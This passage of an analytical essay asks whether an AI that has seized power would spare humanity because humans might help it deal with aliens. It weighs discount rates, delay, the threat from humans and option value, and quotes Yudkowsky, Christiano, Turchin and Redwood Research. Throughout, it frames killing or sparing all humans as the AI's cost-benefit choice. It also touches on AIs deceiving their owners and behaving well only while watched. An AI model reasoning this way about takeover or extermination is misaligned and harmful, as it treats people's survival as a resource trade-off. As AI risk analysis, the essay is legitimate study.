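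$$r = \frac{\ln 50{,}000}{488 \text{ million}} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about 2.2 per hundred million per year. At any higher rate, the AI should not keep humans for the sake of this encounter.

| Discount rate per year | Value left after 488 million years | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | All of it | 50,000 |
| 1 per billion | 61% | 31,000 |
| 1 per hundred million | 0.76% | 380 |
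| 2.2 per hundred million | 0.002% | 1 |
| 1 per ten million | $6 \times 10^{-22}$ | $3 \times 10^{-17}$ |

At the break-even rate, a gain loses half its value every 31 million years. For an economist who discounts at 3 per cent a year, it does so every 23 years, so the AI would have to be extraordinarily patient by human standards. Raising the other inputs would make up for very little impatience. If the benefit were a thousand times larger, the break-even rate would rise only from 2.2 to 3.6 per hundred million a year.

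A paperclip maximizer might not discount at all, because its goal could count every paperclip equally, no matter when it was made. An AI that set out for distant galaxies would also probably be very patient. At the break-even discount rate, a galaxy reached in a billion years would be worth less than a billionth of one held today, so the AI would have little reason to go that far. Redwood Research adds that most kinds of impatience make an AI less likely to seize power, because much of what it wanted could lose its value before it had won. Such an AI would also be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

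Even a perfectly patient AI should discount the benefits of a distant encounter for the risk that it will first be destroyed or replaced by an AI with other goals. The yearly chance of this works like a discount rate. To have an even chance of lasting 488 million years with its goals intact, an AI would have to keep the risk below about 1.4 in a billion per year. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, thinks that a civilization spread over many galaxies would be hard to destroy, but that its values might drift so far that we could say another civilization had taken its place. An AI could guard against drift by checking copies of its goals against one another, but no one knows whether this would work for half a billion years.

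Discounting also gives a moderately impatient AI more reason to spare humans for a small chance of meeting aliens nearby than for a likely encounter far away. An AI that discounted at one part in ten million per year would ignore an encounter 488 million years away. But if it saw a one in 10,000 chance of meeting quiet aliens in the Milky Way within 100,000 years, and the other inputs were unchanged, the benefit of sparing humans would be about ten times the cost, because discounting over that time would barely reduce it.

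### When humans might do harm

Without discounting, keeping humans alive would be worthwhile for the AI as long as $q$ was above one in 50 million. Even that low threshold may not be met, because $q$ is a difference between two chances and can be zero or negative.

If stored records or fakes work just as well as living humans, $q$ is zero. If humans would help in 10 encounters out of 10,000 but hurt in 11, $q$ is minus one in 10,000. Keeping them would then reduce the AI's expected resources by half a millionth, which is 5,000 times the resources needed to support them. Humans might hurt, for example, if they sided with the aliens, or if the aliens were AIs that had killed their own makers and distrusted an AI that hadn't.

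Sparing humans would take few resources, and when $c$ is that small, almost any positive $q$ justifies keeping them and almost any negative $q$ justifies killing them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point about an AI's motives in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that so few resources are at stake that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh them.

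An estimate of $q$ that was off by one in a million could therefore reverse the decision, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. A superintelligence would do better than people, but it might still have very little evidence about aliens when it had to choose.

In his message to future AIs, Turchin writes that it is "safe to say" humans are worth at least one per cent of all the resources an AI could have, which would be 2,000 times the benefit in the example. He bases this figure on the combined value of many possible uses for humans, including pleasing whoever might be running a simulation, but he doesn't derive it from estimates of the separate uses. A list of uses is also weak evidence about $q$ without an equally thorough list of the ways humans could get in the way.

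A reader of Redwood Research's notes gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that an AI would care about humans because of aliens, counting both aliens it might meet and acausal deals with aliens it could never meet. The reader thought that a fair number of aliens would have to be kind in a very particular way, regretting the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere wouldn't make up for it. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about humans surviving for any reason. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they treat such possibilities as niche scenarios and call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

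### A little sunlight

In the example, keeping humans alive takes one ten-billionth of the AI's resources, which is at the upper end of Turchin's estimate for an AI that runs a galaxy. An AI that had only just taken over the Earth would have much less, so setting aside the same amount for humans would take a larger share of its resources.

In the 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates what an AI would give up if it surrounded the sun with collectors but left a gap for light to reach the Earth. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send $77 to a stranger just because he is rich.

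Offering Arnault something he wants wouldn't be enough either. He might pay $77 for a cookie if he badly wanted one, but not if he could buy the same cookie for less elsewhere. Similarly, an AI that expects to meet aliens could get what it wants from humans by keeping stored records, which take fewer resources than keeping people alive. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the idea that an AI would spare people merely because sunlight is plentiful, but it doesn't show that an AI would refuse to give up the sunlight for a larger expected return.

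Giving up the Earth's sunlight would barely slow an expanding AI. If its industry grew in proportion to its energy supply, losing 4.5 parts in ten billion of that supply for ten years would leave it about a seventh of a second behind. Once it held a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the Earth's sunlight would be less than one part in $10^{20}$ of its energy supply. It could also keep people alive without leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that everyone alive needs 800 gigawatts in total, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

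The biosphere is not worth much as fuel either. Soares recalls calculating years ago that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would give an AI less energy than the sun puts out in half a millisecond. That energy would be useful only to an AI that had not yet built many solar collectors.

### The price of delay

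Delay is a more serious drawback of keeping humans alive. An AI that began on Earth would build its early industry there, and it could build faster if it didn't have to keep the planet livable. Christiano thinks climate damage from such rapid growth is much more likely to kill people than collectors around the sun. He guesses avoiding that damage would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research expects a delay of less than a month, and is fairly confident that it would be less than a year.

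A late start puts some galaxies out of reach. Ord calculates that the part of the universe we can still affect loses about one part in five billion of its volume every year, or about three galaxies.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Ord thinks the share of galaxies matters more than the number for most purposes. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or raised the chance of success by that much. By the same reasoning, an AI should accept a year's delay to save humans if they would improve its prospects by more than one part in five billion. In the example, they improve its prospects by 25,000 times that amount.

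The AI would lose a larger share of its territory by delaying in a crowded universe, where neighbours limit its territory long before cosmic expansion does. Suppose it has neighbours on every side that expand as fast as it does, and it would meet them all after 488 million years. If it starts a year late, every border ends up closer to Earth by half the distance its frontier travels in a year. Its territory shrinks by about three parts in a billion, or 15 times Ord's figure. The conditions that make an encounter likely therefore also increase the loss from waiting for humans, but that loss is still far smaller than the benefit in the example.

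A race with another AI on Earth could easily cancel the expected benefit of keeping humans. Two AIs of equal size might have industries that double every month and expect to divide everything eventually in proportion to their size. If one spent three days moving people to safety, its share would fall from 50 to 48.3 per cent, a loss of about 3.5 per cent of what it would have had. That loss is 7,000 times the expected benefit. Christiano considers a conflict between AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. The AIs could agree to share the burden, but only if they trusted each other and remembered to include humans in the deal.

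The table compares these costs with the benefit in the example, again without discounting.

| What the AI gives up | Share of its resources | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, if it holds only the sun | $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 11,000 |
| A month, if cosmic expansion limits its territory | $1.7 \times 10^{-11}$ | 300,000 |
| A month, if neighbours limit its territory | $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 20,000 |
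| A one-in-a-billion extra risk of losing everything | $10^{-9}$ | 5,000 |
| Three days, in a race with an equal rival | 0.035 | 0.00014 |

### Humans as a threat

Surviving humans could resist the AI or build a rival to it. Soares thinks destroying humanity would be easier for the AI than catching every such attempt.

The risk from humans depends on how strong the AI is. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested giving each person several superintelligent guards, which could also run the habitat and look after its inhabitants. The guards would not need much more energy than the people they guarded. If these estimates are right, humans would pose little risk to a mature AI.

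In the example, keeping humans is worth five millionths of everything the AI will ever have, so the AI should accept an extra risk of up to five in a million of losing it all. A young AI that people could still switch off would very probably face a larger risk by keeping them alive. But an attempt to kill everyone might also fail. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that humans are unlikely to die merely as a by-product of the AI's industry, because they would fight back. Levin therefore expects either fairly few deaths or extinction.

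A young AI's decision depends mainly on which choice is more dangerous to it. If it has a 5 per cent chance of losing power when it leaves people alone and a 10 per cent chance when it attacks them, it should leave them alone even if there are no aliens. If the figures are reversed, the prospect of aliens is far too small a consideration to change its decision. Redwood Research suggests that killing most people might help an AI hold on to power, but that sparing them might help it keep human allies for a while. The prospect of aliens could change the decision only later, once humans were harmless. The causal argument could therefore save people only if they had already survived the early period for some other reason.

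### Keeping the option open

Turchin defines the value of preserving humanity as what humans are worth to the AI, minus the risk they pose and the value of their atoms and habitat. He wants this total to be above zero at every moment. Survival does require that, because the AI may kill everyone if the total is negative for one week near the start, even if it would be positive for the next billion years.

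Keeping humans alive may have option value for an AI. The 2023 letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* points out that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and might discover a use for humans that it can't yet foresee.

Suppose the AI has no substitute for living people and thinks $q$ is equally likely to be 0.001 or −0.001. On average $q$ is zero, so an AI that had to make a permanent decision now would not keep them. But if it will learn the answer before it meets anyone, it can keep humans for now and remove them if $q$ turns out to be negative. Half the time it gains five millionths of its resources, and otherwise it loses only the upkeep. This option is worth 2.5 millionths on average, or 25,000 times the upkeep. Even an AI that has no idea whether humans would help or hurt should keep them until it finds out, as long as they do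 no harm in the meantime and it can still remove them later.

A store of brain scans would preserve part of this option using far fewer resources. If the scans kept all but a ten-thousandth of the option's value, living humans would add only 2.5 times the value of the resources needed to keep them alive. If the scans kept all but a hundred-thousandth, keeping anyone alive would no longer be worthwhile.

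One commenter on the letter, writing as an indifferent superintelligence, replied that working out its strategy would be its top priority, and that once it had, its uncertainty would no longer protect anyone.

This seems right about the uncertainty that thinking can remove. But an AI can't work out by thinking alone which aliens live 300 million light years away, so some of the option's value could last until it saw the aliens. It might still conclude quite early that nothing it was likely to see would make living people more useful than scans.

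The option of keeping humans alive is most valuable when the AI knows least, which is also when humans can most easily hurt it. Turchin accepts that human bodies are also worth more to a young AI, as a convenient source of carbon fuel and material for tiny machines. But a young AI probably can't scan everyone yet, which strengthens the case for leaving them alone.

### Letters to a young AI

Turchin wrote his message for this period. He and a critic argued about it in the discussion of the 2023 letter. Turchin put the chance that such letters work at 1 to 10 per cent, and the critic put it at roughly zero. The critic accepted that the argument about trading with aliens had a small but real chance of being correct, but did not believe that an AI could be clever enough to wipe out humanity, fail to think of the argument, and then recognize its merit when it read a letter.

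Turchin agreed that a superintelligence wouldn't need the letter. He wrote it for an AI that has just turned against its makers and is still planning its next moves. That AI has limited abilities and little time, and some of its choices are irreversible, so it might matter which considerations it comes across first. This is a fair answer, but it limits the letter to a narrow range of AIs, those capable enough to be dangerous and to understand the argument but not yet capable enough to have thought of it.

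Turchin's 2021 text gives a lower figure of about 1 per cent and lists cases in which the message would fail. For instance, it would have no effect on an AI that ignores small chances of large payoffs or wrongly believes it is already benevolent, and little effect on AIs at war with each other. The message is also supposed to work early on, when the threat from humans would matter much more to the AI than aliens it might meet in half a billion years. Turchin therefore relies more on the possibility that the AI is being tested in a simulation, which would be an immediate danger.

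Letters might also work as training data. A commenter on the 2023 letter thought it too late to argue with a fully formed superintelligence, but saw a small chance that such texts would affect the goals of an AI trained on them. Turchin worries that existing writing about AI has the opposite effect, because so much of it describes how an AI would deceive its owners and take over the world, and an AI might treat this as a description of how it should behave. *Epistle to the Successor*, a later reworking of the letter, is also meant for training data, although its author calls the effort probably "quixotic". An AI could pick up a habit of sparing its creators even if the argument about aliens is unsound, but it might lose the habit when it noticed the mistake.

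The texts could also backfire. When one reader asked Bing, Microsoft's chatbot, about the 2023 letter, it answered that an AI might take some of the reasons as threats or blackmail. Another reader feared that telling an AI it might be in a simulation would teach it to behave well only while someone could be watching. Near the end of his message, Turchin says that at least one of several grand claims about himself is true, including that he is a messenger from the owners of the simulation. He says he does this to stop other people from manipulating AIs with similar claims, but the passage would give an AI good reason to trust the rest of the message less.

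### Why humans and not everything else

If a small chance of a large gain can justify keeping humans, it might justify keeping anything. Aliens could value beetles, or a particular asteroid. An AI that spent one ten-billionth of its resources on preserving each object would run out after ten billion objects. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Arnault, who could give away $77 at a time at random until he was bankrupt and still be very unlikely to fund any particular cause.

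Turchin considers the objection that an AI might ignore small chances of large payoffs. He answers that some of the chances in his message are not small, such as the chance of being in a simulation, which he puts above one half. The simulation chance does not support an argument about meeting aliens. In the worked example, however, the chance that humans improve an encounter is $p \times q$, or one in 2,000, and people sensibly insure against less likely events. The objection is stronger near the break-even point, where the chance is one in a hundred million, because an AI could hardly tell such a chance from zero, or from an equal chance of harm.

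The term $c$ already measures what else the AI could do with the same resources, so the number of other causes is not a reason to reject humans. A paperclip maximizer should keep every object that passes the test and no others. But if nearly everything seems to pass, its guesses are probably too generous, and it needs evidence linking a particular object to a better result.

There is more such evidence for humans than for an asteroid. Aliens who have built AIs of their own have an obvious reason to ask what happened on Earth. Each AI has only one set of creators, while there are millions of asteroids near the sun and presumably many similar ones around other stars. An AI could also map an asteroid thoroughly before using it, but recording everything about eight billion people would be much harder.

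These considerations give an AI a reason to keep good records of humans in particular. Keeping people alive needs a further reason, such as aliens who can tell an unbroken history from a reconstruction, or experiments that an emulation can't reproduce. The AI could also keep its original code and a log of its early decisions, which would take up almost no space. If the aliens could authenticate these records, they might learn more about the AI's character from them than from a planet of survivors. In that case, having the records would lower $q$ for humans.

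An AI might also conclude that keeping humans was marginally worthwhile, yet never act on that conclusion. Redwood Research observes that people and organizations are very bad at carrying out extremely small priorities that take few resources and have little to do with their main work, although an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at it. Its planning would have to flag humans as an exception before it rebuilt the Earth, for a benefit of five millionths that might not come for half a billion years.
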